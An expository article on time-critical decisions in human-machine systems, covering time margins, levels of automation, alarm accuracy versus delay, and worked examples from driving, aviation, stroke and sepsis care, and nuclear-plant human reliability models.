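# Time-critical decisions and the design of human-AI systems under time pressure

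## What makes a decision time-critical

A time-critical decision is one that loses its value if it comes too late. For example, a driver must brake before impact, a pilot must abort a takeoff while there is enough runway left to stop, and a bank must halt a faulty trading program before the money is gone. People make some of these decisions and machines make others. Many involve both, as when a computer detects a danger and a person chooses the response, or when a computer acts unless a person stops it in time. The designer of such a system has to find out how much time the situation leaves and how long each person or machine would need to decide, and then choose which of them may act.

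### Origins in aviation and process control

The subject comes from human factors research, the study of how people perform with equipment and how to design equipment to suit them. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. The first focused on the design of displays and controls. The second focused on engineering models of the whole control loop, including the operator, and the third on computers that help the operator decide or carry out the decision.

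In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a list of what people and machines each did better. It listed quick response to control signals as a strength of machines, and improvisation and judgement as strengths of people. The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Adaptive Automation* (2003) that a person who is better at a task may not stay better over long hours or under time pressure, so the designer has to decide both who does what and when. His argument opposes a permanent division of tasks, which a designer could take from the list by giving every fast task to a machine.

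The other root is process control, the running of chemical works and power stations. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator, since the classic design leaves the operator in charge of abnormal conditions. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as having very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. Operators are likely to have the least time in those abnormal conditions.

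In a 1999 mathematical analysis of aborted takeoffs, Inagaki defined time-criticality as the window after an abnormal event within which a person or machine must take corrective action. In his model, a task should go to the machine when the human cannot respond effectively within that window.

### Time available, time required and time margin

Inagaki's window starts when the event occurs. For design work, it helps to start the window when a decider can first detect the problem, because nobody can respond before then. *Time available* is the interval from that moment to the last moment at which starting a given action still works.

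*Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) recounts an incident that shows how far apart the two starting points can be. In 1985 the rightmost engine of a Boeing 747 failed near San Francisco while the aircraft was flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet. The autopilot countered the sideways swing by lowering the left wing, and the pilots focused on their falling airspeed. When the captain finally disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived, and he regained control at 9,500 feet. The window had opened when the engine failed, but the autopilot's corrections gave the crew little sign of how hard the aircraft had become to control.

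The interval for a decision ends at the last moment when the action can still be *started*, which comes before the accident. This moment differs from one action to another. For example, a driver may still have time to swerve when it is too late to stop. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. According to Inagaki, the instruction comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, but pilots have only 5 seconds to respond. The aircraft needs the remaining time to change its height.

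*Time required* is the time a decider needs to notice, understand, choose and start the action. The same driver brakes sooner on one day than on another, so time required is a distribution and no single number describes it. The *time margin* is the difference:

time margin = time available − time required

Because the time required varies, the margin varies too, and designers need to know the chance that it falls below zero. An average can hide that chance. Suppose a driver has 2 seconds to respond and, in a hundred similar cases, needs less than 1.2 seconds in half of them but more than 2 seconds in five. The median margin is 0.8 seconds, but one case in twenty still ends in a crash.

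A decision is *time-critical* when its margin is small or negative for at least one possible decider. The term therefore describes a relation between a decider and a situation. If a danger leaves one second to respond, a person who needs two seconds will be too late, but a braking computer that needs a tenth of a second will have ample time. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) lists time sensitivity among the features of the context in which people and AI systems decide together. It observes that some decisions allow a long dialogue, while others demand an immediate response with very little interaction. This describes the setting correctly but doesn't specify for whom the time is short.

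### The felt deadline and the real one

*Time pressure* is the demand a person experiences when time is short. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, define it as the urgency to make decisions within a limited period. Time pressure can change how people judge, but it is a poor measure of the time margin, because a person can feel pressed when the margin is large or feel no pressure when it is small.

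In 1992 the pilots of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They had not switched the computer to angle mode, so the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, which was far steeper. Inagaki reports that the crew noticed nothing until the last second. The last moment when they could have climbed to safety passed while the approach still seemed ordinary to them.

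Suppose a shopper sees a web page counting down the last three minutes of an offer, so she hurries and skips the reviews. The countdown then restarts at ten minutes. She was under real time pressure, but the decision was never time-critical, because she would have lost nothing by buying an hour later. Operators' reports of how rushed they feel therefore cannot replace a measurement of the margin.

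### What the margin depends on

Whether a decision is time-critical depends partly on the decider's skill, attention and sensors. When a ball rolls into the street, an experienced driver expects a child to follow it, a learner sees only the ball, and a driver who is reading a message doesn't notice the ball at all. A radar that works in fog may detect an obstacle before a person could see it. If so, giving the decision to a system that uses the radar lengthens the time available as well as shortening the time required.

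Context covers the rules, the staffing and the weather. A pharmacist who spots a dangerous dose at noon can reach the prescriber in minutes, but the same pharmacist needs far longer at midnight when working alone under a rule that only the prescriber may change the dose. Weather usually affects the time available rather than the time needed. A wet road lengthens the stopping distance, so the last moment for braking comes sooner. Similarly, weight, weather and runway length change the speed up to which a crew can still abort a takeoff.

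The time available for a decision depends partly on speed, distance and how the event unfolds. A driver who closes slowly on a lorry has many seconds to respond, while a car that cuts in just ahead leaves almost none. Inagaki analysed this case for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the vehicle in front. He listed the ways the driver and the system can be tracking different cars, for instance when the driver wrongly believes the system has detected the new car. But a collision can follow even when both have detected it, if it cuts in too abruptly and too close. Neither the driver nor the system then has enough time to respond, so a better display would not help.

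In practice the three vary together, and the least practised operators get the shortest notice. Inagaki compares modes of transport by the quality of their operators and the time they get. A system that warns pilots of terrain ahead issues a caution 40 to 60 seconds before a potential conflict and a stronger warning at 20 to 30 seconds. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact, and designers cannot assume that the driver is well trained.

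### Four functions inside one decision

A delay can arise at any point between the first signal and the first movement of a control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out.

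TCAS can be divided along these lines. It acquires information by sending radio interrogations to nearby aircraft, whose replies reveal their position and altitude. It analyses the replies by testing range and altitude to determine whether an aircraft is a threat. It then selects a climb or a descent, and coordinates the choice with the other aircraft if that aircraft also carries TCAS. The pilot has to fly the manoeuvre. Faster interrogations or threat tests would save time in the early functions but would not shorten the pilot's response.

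Giving people more information sooner can distract them from a more urgent task. For this reason, when an engine catches fire during takeoff, some aircraft delay the fire bell until they have climbed to, say, 400 feet. A prompt decision can also fail in its execution. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 began to climb immediately when the terrain warning sounded, but they left the speed brakes extended from the descent. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes automatically at full thrust could have prevented the crash. *Improving Time-Critical Decision Making in Life-Threatening Situations* recommends that organisations classify situations by both how time-critical the decision is and how time-critical its implementation is.

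### Levels of automation

For each of the four functions, a designer can choose a *level of automation*, meaning how much the machine does by itself. The scale of levels comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan later simplified the scale as follows.

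| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
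| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Levels 5 to 7 are the important ones for time-critical decisions. At level 5 the machine does nothing until the person answers, so the person's response time adds to the machine's processing time. At level 6 the machine acts unless the person stops it within a limited time, called the *veto window*. The window must be long enough for a person to notice, understand and object, but the window and the machine's processing time must together fit into the time available. If 10 seconds are available and the machine uses 1, the window can last at most 9 seconds, which is too short for a person who needs 12. At level 7 the person learns of the action afterwards and can at best undo it.

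Combat aircraft have had a level 6 system for avoiding the ground. The computer warns the pilot to pull up and takes control if the pilot does not respond aggressively. Inagaki holds that humans keep final authority up to level 5 but not at level 6, so this system breaks the principle that a human must always have final authority. Breaking that principle can have benefits. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant at levels 5, 6 and 7, varying the reliability of the operator and the machine. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, and level 7 gave the best results for mental workload. These results come from a model of one procedure and do not transfer directly to other plants or tasks.

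*Trading of authority* is the passing of the right to decide from person to machine, or back, during operation. For example, pilots fly the takeoff, hand navigation to the automation in cruise and take part of it back for the landing. A *takeover request* is a machine's request that a person resume control within a stated time. A *safe default* is what the designer has chosen for the system to do if nobody decides in time, such as a train braking when the driver lets go of a handle. *Overreliance* is following a machine's advice when that advice is wrong.

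The scale is a vocabulary for design options, and its value as a theory of behaviour is in doubt. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions often differ from what people observe there. A designer who knows that a system is at level 6 knows what happens if the operator stays silent, but still has to measure how often the operator will catch a mistake in time.

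### Misses, false alarms and the cost of waiting

A person or system watching for danger can fail to detect a real danger (a *miss*) or report one that is not there (a *false alarm*). More evidence makes both errors less likely, but it takes time to collect.

Taking more readings makes an alarm more accurate but delays it. Suppose a sensor's readings average 0 in normal conditions and 1 in danger, with random noise whose standard deviation is 1, and an alarm sounds when the average of the readings exceeds 0.5. With one reading, the system misses 31% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 31% of normal cases. Both rates fall to 16% with 4 readings and to about 2% with 16. If each reading takes a tenth of a second, 16 readings take 1.6 seconds instead of 0.1. The noise in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of readings, so halving it takes four times as long, and even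 that assumes the errors in successive readings are independent.

Moving the alarm threshold takes no extra time, but it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. With 4 readings, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts misses from 16% to 7% but raises false alarms to 31%.

People also trade accuracy for speed. In the models of human choice that Neerincx and colleagues review, a person decides once the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold. A shortage of time can lower that threshold, making the decision faster but less accurate. In a changing situation, the person also has to keep judging whether waiting longer will improve the outcome or only delay it. Once the available time has run out, waiting no longer helps, because a correct alarm that comes too late for any action is no more useful than a missed one.

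A low alarm threshold gains time at the first alarm, but the false alarms it produces may increase the time a driver requires to respond to a later one. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (*Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*) found in experiments that false alarms reduced drivers' trust in the warning system and lengthened the time they took to brake.

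## Calculating how much time a situation leaves

The time available depends mainly on how a danger develops and how long the remedy takes to work. A designer can therefore often estimate it before measuring anyone's reactions. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the actions that would still help.
2. For each action, find the last moment at which starting it still works, counting from the start of the danger.
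3. Subtract the detection delay, which is the time from the start of the danger until the decider can first detect it.
4. Repeat the calculation for each possible decider and each set of conditions.

### A car and an obstacle

Suppose a crate falls onto the road at night, 150 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The driver cannot see the crate until the car is 90 m away. Braking to a stop would help, as would swerving if the next lane is free.

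A car that brakes steadily needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. On a dry road, with an assumed deceleration of 7 m/s², that comes to 64.3 m. The driver must therefore start braking within the first 85.7 m, which the car covers in 2.86 seconds. The crate is invisible for the first 60 m, or 2 seconds, so the driver has 0.86 seconds to decide. The same answer follows directly from the distance at which the driver first sees the crate:

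time available = (distance at detection − stopping distance) / speed = (90 − 64.3) / 30 = 0.86 s

The table shows the same calculation for a lower speed, a wet road (4 m/s²) and a radar that detects the crate at 130 m.

| Speed | Road | Stopping distance | Time available to the driver (90 m) | Time available to the radar (130 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | dry | 64 m | 0.86 s | 2.19 s |
| 30 m/s | wet | 113 m | −0.75 s | 0.58 s |
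| 25 m/s | dry | 45 m | 1.81 s | 3.41 s |
| 25 m/s | wet | 78 m | 0.48 s | 2.08 s |

On the dry road, the driver has more than twice as much time if the car goes a sixth slower, because it takes longer to reach the crate and needs less room to stop. On the wet road at 30 m/s, the last moment to brake passes 0.75 seconds before the driver can see the crate, so faster reactions would not help the driver stop in time. A system that uses the radar, however, still has 0.58 seconds to start braking.

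The deadline for swerving is different from the deadline for braking. If the car must move 2 m sideways and the wet road allows a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the manoeuvre takes about 1.2 seconds, or 35 m of travel. That leaves the driver 1.8 seconds in which to start it. A designer who considered only braking would have concluded that the driver could do nothing.

### Hard deadlines and growing harm

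Braking on the wet road reduces the damage even when it cannot prevent the crash. The car hits the crate at about 13 m/s if the driver brakes as soon as the crate is visible, and at about 20 m/s if the driver brakes one second later. There is a last moment when braking can prevent a crash, and after that moment any further delay makes the crash more severe.

*Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 1997) describes several ways delay can cause harm. Under *urgency*, the harm grows throughout the delay. Under a *deadline*, delay does little or no harm until a certain moment and then a great deal. Under an *uncertain deadline*, the decision-maker knows only how likely the deadline is to fall at each moment. Suppose a deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 10 and 20 minutes from now. Acting at the average, 15 minutes, will be too late half the time, while acting at 11 minutes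 will be too late only one time in ten.

### Stroke

In an ischaemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery and brain tissue dies for lack of blood. Doctors can dissolve the clot with a drug. *Revolution in acute ischaemic stroke care* summarises nine randomised trials of this treatment, with 6,756 patients. When treatment started within 90 minutes, doctors had to treat 5 patients to gain one additional excellent outcome, but when it started after 3 to 4.5 hours, they had to treat 9. The benefit shrinks gradually, but the drug's UK licence sets a hard deadline of 4.5 hours.

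Doctors can also pull clots out of large arteries with a device, a procedure called thrombectomy. *Time to Treatment With Endovascular Thrombectomy and Outcomes From Ischemic Stroke* (Saver, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) pooled the records of 1,287 patients from five trials that randomly assigned patients to thrombectomy plus medical therapy or to medical therapy alone. When thrombectomy began 3 hours after the first symptoms, it multiplied the odds of a less disabled outcome by 2.79. The figure fell to 1.98 at 6 hours and 1.57 at 8 hours.

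The pooled data included 390 patients in whom doctors had largely restored blood flow. With each additional hour of delay, about 67 fewer of these patients per 1,000 had a less disabled outcome, and about 52 fewer per 1,000 could live independently. The death rate showed no clear change.

These trials randomised the treatment but not the delay, so the comparison at any given hour is fair. The decline from hour to hour, however, could partly reflect differences between early and late patients. For example, 2% of the patients who entered within two hours had come from another hospital, compared with 62% of those who entered between four and six hours. Saver and colleagues adjusted for age, severity and other factors, and the decline fits what doctors know about how brain tissue dies, so delay probably causes most of it.

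The estimated hourly loss depends on whether delay is measured from the first symptoms or from arrival at hospital. The Hospitalist's *Investigate approaches to shorten times further* quotes the researchers' estimate that, for every 1,000 patients, restoring blood flow 15 minutes sooner after arrival would leave 39 less disabled. That is about 156 per hour, more than twice the figure measured from the first symptoms. This may be because hospitals record arrival times precisely, whereas the researchers had to count a stroke as starting when the patient was last known to be well.

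Saver and colleagues found that the benefit was no longer statistically significant after 7 hours and 18 minutes. Only 79 patients had entered the trials after six hours, too few for a precise estimate, and the best estimate at 8 hours still favoured treatment, so the result does not establish a hard deadline.

Later trials did find benefit beyond that point, in patients whose scans showed brain tissue that doctors could still save. *A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions* summarises two of them. In the DAWN trial, which treated patients after 6 to 24 hours, 49% of those who had thrombectomy regained independence, compared with 13% of those who did not have it. In DEFUSE 3, at 6 to 16 hours, the figures were 45% and 17%. Both trials stopped early because the treatment was working, and stopping for that reason tends to exaggerate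 the size of a benefit. They also selected patients whose brain tissue had survived unusually long, so their results do not mean that other patients can wait.

### Sepsis and the dispute over causation

Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with antibiotics, but they disagree about how much each hour of delay matters. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) covers 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals in New York, where the state required hospitals to follow a protocol that included a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics. The odds of dying in hospital were 4% higher for each additional hour before antibiotics. When staff took six hours to complete all three steps, mortality was about 3 percentage points higher than when they finished within the first hour.

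This was an observational study, so the patients who waited may have differed from those who did not. The estimated harm of delay will be too low if doctors treat the sickest patients first, and too high if patients with confusing symptoms wait longer and are also frailer. Seymour and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could explain their result only if it were at least twice as common among patients treated an hour later and also raised the odds of death by more than 35%. They still regarded causation as unproven.

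*Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality* (Pak, Young and colleagues, 2023) criticises four common choices in this research. Many analyses adjust for few patient characteristics, include patients with very long delays, and mix sepsis with septic shock, the severe form in which blood pressure collapses. They also fit a straight line, which assumes that every hour of delay does equal harm. If the risk stays flat for three hours and then climbs, a straight line will wrongly show harm in the first hour.

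*Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* reports a curve of roughly this kind in 15,317 patients. Risk was lowest at around half an hour and rose more noticeably after about three hours. The study also shows how much the mix of patients matters. Of those who received antibiotics within an hour, 35.9% died, compared with 47.4% of the others, but after adjustment for severity and other factors, early treatment lowered the hazard of death by only about 6%.

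The effect of an hour's delay may also depend on how severe the illness is. *Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock* followed 3,035 patients. Receiving antibiotics within an hour was associated with 34% lower odds of death in patients with septic shock. In patients without shock, the reduction was 15% and not statistically significant. The margins of error overlap, so the study does not establish that the two groups differ.

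A trial that randomises the delay avoids these problems. *Prehospital antibiotics in the ambulance for sepsis*, by Alam, Oskam and colleagues, reports one from the Netherlands in which ambulance crews gave antibiotics to one group of patients and the other group received usual care. Earlier antibiotics did not significantly reduce deaths. According to The Hospitalist, the groups had 1,535 and 1,137 patients, and one of the researchers cautioned that countries with slower ambulances than the Netherlands might see a different result. The trial also selected patients by an abnormal temperature and a fast pulse or fast breathing, which many people without shock have.

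The studies strongly support treating septic shock at once, but it remains unclear whether the first hour matters for patients without shock. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality* reports that a task force of the Infectious Diseases Society of America declined to support a one-hour target. The task force was concerned that an hour might be too short to investigate properly and that the target would lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

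A target can also cover the wrong part of the delay. *The association between antibiotic delay intervals and hospital mortality* (2021) found that doctors took a median of 2.7 hours after a patient's first assessment to order antibiotics, and staff then took only 0.6 hours to give them. A hospital that measures only the time from order to treatment would miss most of the delay.

### When to stop gathering evidence

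More evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision and the expected improvement outweighs the harm done in the meantime. The danger sensor's alarm, for example, was wrong in 16% of cases after 4 readings and in about 2% after 16. Suppose a wrong answer does 100 units of harm and the delay for each reading does 1 unit. The expected total harm is then lowest with 9 readings, at 16 units, compared with 20 units for 4 readings and 18 for 16. If delay does three times as much harm, the best number of readings falls to 4.

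With a hard deadline, waiting does no harm until the last moment, so the decider should use every reading that fits and could still change the decision. If each reading takes a tenth of a second, eight fit into the 0.86 seconds that the driver had on the dry road. In practice fewer would fit, since the decider also needs time to respond to the last reading.

A decider who checks after every reading can stop sooner when the answer is already clear. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, analyse a choice between a known reward and an uncertain one that the decider can observe only through noisy readings. After j readings, the next one can raise the expected reward by at most

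σ / √(2πj(j + 1))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ is 10, the second reading is worth at most 2.8 units, the third 1.6, the fourth 1.2 and the fifth 0.9. If each reading costs 1 unit in delay, and carrying out the choice costs nothing, the fifth is never worth waiting for. The value of a reading reaches its maximum only when the two options look equally good. When one option is clearly ahead, even the second reading may not be worth its cost.

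In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge (1991) applied the same principle to calculation. Their program, Protos, calculated the probability of a disease in steps. Before each step, it compared the expected benefit of a more precise probability with the harm of delaying treatment, and it stopped when the benefit no longer exceeded the harm. They measured harm in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death.

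One test concerned a patient who might have a life-threatening breathing problem that called for dangerous ventilation therapy. Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the therapy, the same answer the full calculation would have given. When the researchers lowered the harm of delay, Protos ran for 40 seconds and stopped because further calculation could no longer change its recommendation.

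Protos demonstrated the method on simplified cases, and one of its two designers supplied its estimates of harm. It also looked only one step ahead, so it could stop too early when two more steps could change the decision but one could not.

Sometimes there is no time to make this comparison, so an organisation has to make it in advance. *Improving Time-Critical Decision Making in Life-Threatening Situations* describes a fighter pilot whose landing gear buckled on the runway. His squadron's rule was to eject if the aircraft was moving faster than 50 knots near the end of the runway. He was moving at about 140 knots, and he ejected about five seconds after the failure.

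A rule of this kind works only if people are ready to carry it out. *Improving Time-Critical Decision Making in Life-Threatening Situations* describes a second case, in which army doctors treated a soldier who was not breathing. Policy required them to cut an airway in his throat after three failed attempts to insert a breathing tube. One doctor tried five times. Another hesitated to make the cut because he had practised it only once, on a dog. He eventually opened the airway, but the soldier died.

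### How the estimate goes wrong

The average time available can hide dangerous cases, just as the average time required can. If half the days are wet, the driver at 25 m/s has 1.14 seconds on average. A driver who always needs one second would seem to have enough time, but would stop too late on every wet day.

The most likely case can mislead in the same way. Horvitz and Seiver describe an unconscious motorcyclist whose most probable injury was severe, permanent brain damage, for which speed usually makes little difference. But there was a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull, for which speed matters greatly. They therefore measure urgency by the *expected cost of delayed action*, which is the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action later. Suppose an hour's delay cuts the chance of surviving such bleeding by 30 percentage points and makes no difference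 to the other injury. The expected cost of that hour is 0.1 × 30, or 3 percentage points, whereas it would be zero if only the most likely diagnosis were considered.

Another mistake is to forget the time the action itself takes. The car reaches the crate 3 seconds after the driver first sees it, but braking takes more than 2 of those seconds. In the thrombectomy trials, the median time from first symptoms to the start of the procedure was 238 minutes, and the median time from first symptoms to restored blood flow was 286 minutes. A planner who counted only the time until the procedure began would leave out about 48 minutes. Paramedics make a similar calculation when choosing between treating a patient at the roadside and driving straight to hospital. If roadside treatment holds off 10 minutes of deterioration but takes 15 minutes to give, the patient loses 5 minutes.

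Designers can also underestimate the time available by treating a reversible choice as final. A driver who is unsure about the crate can brake lightly and release the brake if the road is clear. Light braking at 2 m/s² from the moment the crate is visible extends the time to decide on a full stop from 0.86 to 1.25 seconds. A doctor can start antibiotics on weak evidence and stop them if the tests come back negative, although side effects may already have occurred. The pilot had no intermediate option because he could not reverse an ejection.

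## Estimating how long people and AI systems take to decide

The time margin depends on both the time a situation leaves and the time a response requires. A designer needs both to calculate the probability that a response comes too late.

### The probability of being late

No response can take less than zero seconds, but any response can take much longer than usual. Response times therefore tend to bunch around a typical value, with a long tail of slow ones. A *log-normal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Two numbers define it: the median, m, and the log-spread, σ, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm. If the time available is t, then

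P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose a driver's response time to the crate on the road has a median of 1.5 seconds and a log-spread of 0.4, so about two-thirds of responses take between 1.0 and 2.2 seconds. Suppose an automatic braking system's response time has a median of 0.3 seconds and a log-spread of 0.2. The table shows the formula's results for three of the available times from the braking example, on the assumption that the system detects the crate no earlier than the driver does.

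| Conditions | Time available | Driver too late | Machine too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s, dry road | 1.81 s | 32% | almost never |
| 30 m/s, dry road | 0.86 s | 92% | almost never |
| 25 m/s, wet road | 0.48 s | 99.8% | 1% |

In the first row, the driver's median response is 0.3 seconds faster than it needs to be, but the driver still brakes too late in about a third of cases. This driver would need 3.8 seconds to brake in time in 99 cases out of 100.

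More consistent response times can make a driver less safe when little time is available. If training halved the log-spread to 0.2 without changing the median, the chance of responding too late would fall from 32% to 17% with 1.81 seconds available, but rise from 92% to 99.7% with 0.86 seconds. Only unusually fast responses are in time at 0.86 seconds, and the training would remove most of them.

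The time available varies too. If both times are log-normal and independent, the formula still works with the median of each and with σ replaced by √(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two log-spreads. If the driver above always has exactly 3 seconds, they are late in 4% of cases. If the time available has a median of 3 seconds and a log-spread of 0.5, they are late in 14%. Assuming independence is often too optimistic. Fog, for example, hides an obstacle for longer, which leaves less time to decide, and also makes it harder to recognise, which slows the decision.

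### How people trade accuracy for speed

Part of the variation in response times comes from how much evidence people accumulate before they answer. In the *drift-diffusion model*, the simplest account of this process, evidence grows at an average rate v, with noise of size s, until it reaches a threshold a for one answer or −a for the other. The model then gives

P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

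mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The time needed to see the signal and to move a hand or foot comes on top.

With v and s both equal to 1 and time in seconds, a threshold of 1 produces 12% errors and a mean decision time of 0.76 seconds. Raising the threshold to 2 reduces errors to 2% but increases the mean decision time to 1.93 seconds, which is the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. A response time is therefore hard to interpret without an error rate, because people can respond faster by accepting more errors, as they do when an experimenter tells them to hurry.

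Poor evidence makes decisions both slower and less accurate. If fog halves v while the threshold stays at 1, errors rise from 12% to 27% and the mean decision time rises from 0.76 to 0.92 seconds. The model describes quick choices between two known answers. It is much less reliable for a control-room crew that has to work out which of a dozen faults has occurred.

Time pressure also changes what people look at. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, review laboratory studies in which people under pressure concentrated on the information they thought important and neglected the rest. Narrower attention saves time if the person knows where the decisive signal will appear, but it does harm if the signal is somewhere else. In other studies, people worked faster or fell back on habit.

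Some of these adaptations are sensible. Someone who examines each option thoroughly may run out of time after only one or two, whereas someone using a simpler rule learns something about several good ones. Maule and Summers cite evidence that simpler rules can give better results when time is short. Two explanations for why performance usually suffers are that stress distracts people and that keeping track of the time uses attention the task needs.

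In one experiment in the review, more responses came too late as the deadline tightened, and a single subgroup of participants accounted for all the late responses. An average over all participants would have suggested that everyone had a small risk of being late, when a few people had a large one. However, most of this research used students choosing between hypothetical flats or gambles. Maule and Summers themselves surveyed 220 experienced people in organisations, most of them managers or directors, but asked them to describe a past decision, which can't show what people do in two seconds.

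### Experts who recognise what to do

Much of the laboratory work assumes that a person compares options. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about their decisions at fires and found that they seldom compared options. The commanders recognised the kind of fire they were facing, which brought a workable action to mind. Klein called this a *recognition-primed decision*.

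Recognition-primed decision-making takes three forms, which need different amounts of time. In the quickest, the commander recognises the situation and carries out the first action that comes to mind. If the situation is puzzling, the commander first tries to reconstruct the events that could have led to it. If the situation is clear but the commander is unsure whether the action would work, the commander imagines carrying it out, and changes or drops it if it would fail. Even then, the commander considers one action at a time and stops at the first that would work.

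Experience therefore speeds up decisions by removing the need to compare options, but only in situations that the expert recognises. Suppose a commander recognises nine fires in ten and acts in 10 seconds, but needs a minute to work out the tenth. The average is 15 seconds, yet with 30 seconds available the commander would still be late at the one fire in ten that is unusual. A single bell-shaped curve would describe this commander's decision times badly because they fall into two separate groups.

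Klein's evidence comes from interviews after the event, in which people may remember a decision as more immediate than it was. Interviews also can't show how often experts misidentify a situation. But fires with high stakes and incomplete information are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and the interviews are better evidence of what experts do at them than experiments in which students choose flats.

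### The Human Cognitive Reliability formula

Nuclear engineers wanted numbers for the same problem. In 1984 Hannaman and colleagues proposed the *Human Cognitive Reliability* (HCR) formula, which estimates the probability that a control-room crew has not responded by time T:

P(no response by T) = exp(−[(T/T½ − γ) / η]^β)

T½ is the crew's median response time. The constants γ, η and β depend on which of three types of behaviour, as classified by the engineer Jens Rasmussen, the task requires. Skill-based behaviour is practised and almost automatic. Rule-based behaviour follows a known procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, the crew works out an answer from its understanding of the plant.

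| Behaviour | γ | η | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.7 | 0.407 | 1.2 |
| Rule-based | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.9 |
| Knowledge-based | 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.8 |

All three sets of constants give a probability of one half when T equals T½, as they should. They differ in how quickly the probability falls after that.

The analyst first corrects the median for the crew's circumstances:

T½ = nominal T½ × (1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)(1 + K₃)

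K₁ runs from −0.22 for experts to 0.44 for novices. K₂, for stress, is 0 in normal activity, 0.28 in a potential emergency and 0.44 in a grave one. It is also 0.28 when so little is happening that vigilance drops. K₃ runs from −0.22 for an excellent interface to 0.92 for an extremely poor one.

Hannaman's example is a pressurised-water reactor whose automatic shutdown has failed, so the crew must insert the control rods by hand. The nominal median response time is 25 seconds: 10 to detect the failure and 15 to act. K₁ and K₃ are 0 because the crew is well trained and the interface is good, and K₂ is 0.28 because the situation is a potential emergency. This raises the median to 32 seconds. If the crew has 79 seconds to respond, the constants for skill-based behaviour give a 0.0029 probability that it doesn't respond in time, or about 3 in 1,000.

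That probability is very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the median were 40 seconds instead of 32, the probability would be 2%, nearly seven times as high. With the median at 32 seconds, it would be 6% if the analyst judged the task rule-based and 13% if knowledge-based. The classification alone can change the result by a factor of more than 40, and the rules for classifying a task leave room for disagreement.

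In the late 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute, which had sponsored the formula, timed crews in power-station simulators. These Operator Reliability Experiments did not confirm that the three kinds of behaviour had distinct curves. The institute's later method, HCR/ORE, replaced the three curves with the log-normal formula from the braking example, using a median and log-spread for each kind of signal and response. For the reactor crew, an assumed log-spread of 0.4 gives a 1.2% chance of not responding in time, four times the original estimate.

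Neither version solves the problem of estimating small probabilities. Simulator studies include too few runs to observe a failure that happens 3 times in 1,000, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve far beyond most of the data. The original formula also used the same curve for crews that never noticed the signal and crews that noticed it but responded slowly, although these failures have different causes. It also left out crews that act promptly on a wrong diagnosis.

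### How the US nuclear regulator treats time

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now has a method that separates being late from being wrong. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, set it out. It splits the probability of human error into two parts. In the NRC's notation, Pt is the probability that the time is insufficient, and Pc is the probability of a cognitive failure, such as missing a signal or choosing a wrong action, when there is enough time. The two combine as

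P(error) = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)

If a crew would be late in 14% of cases and wrong in 5% of the rest, it fails in about 18%.

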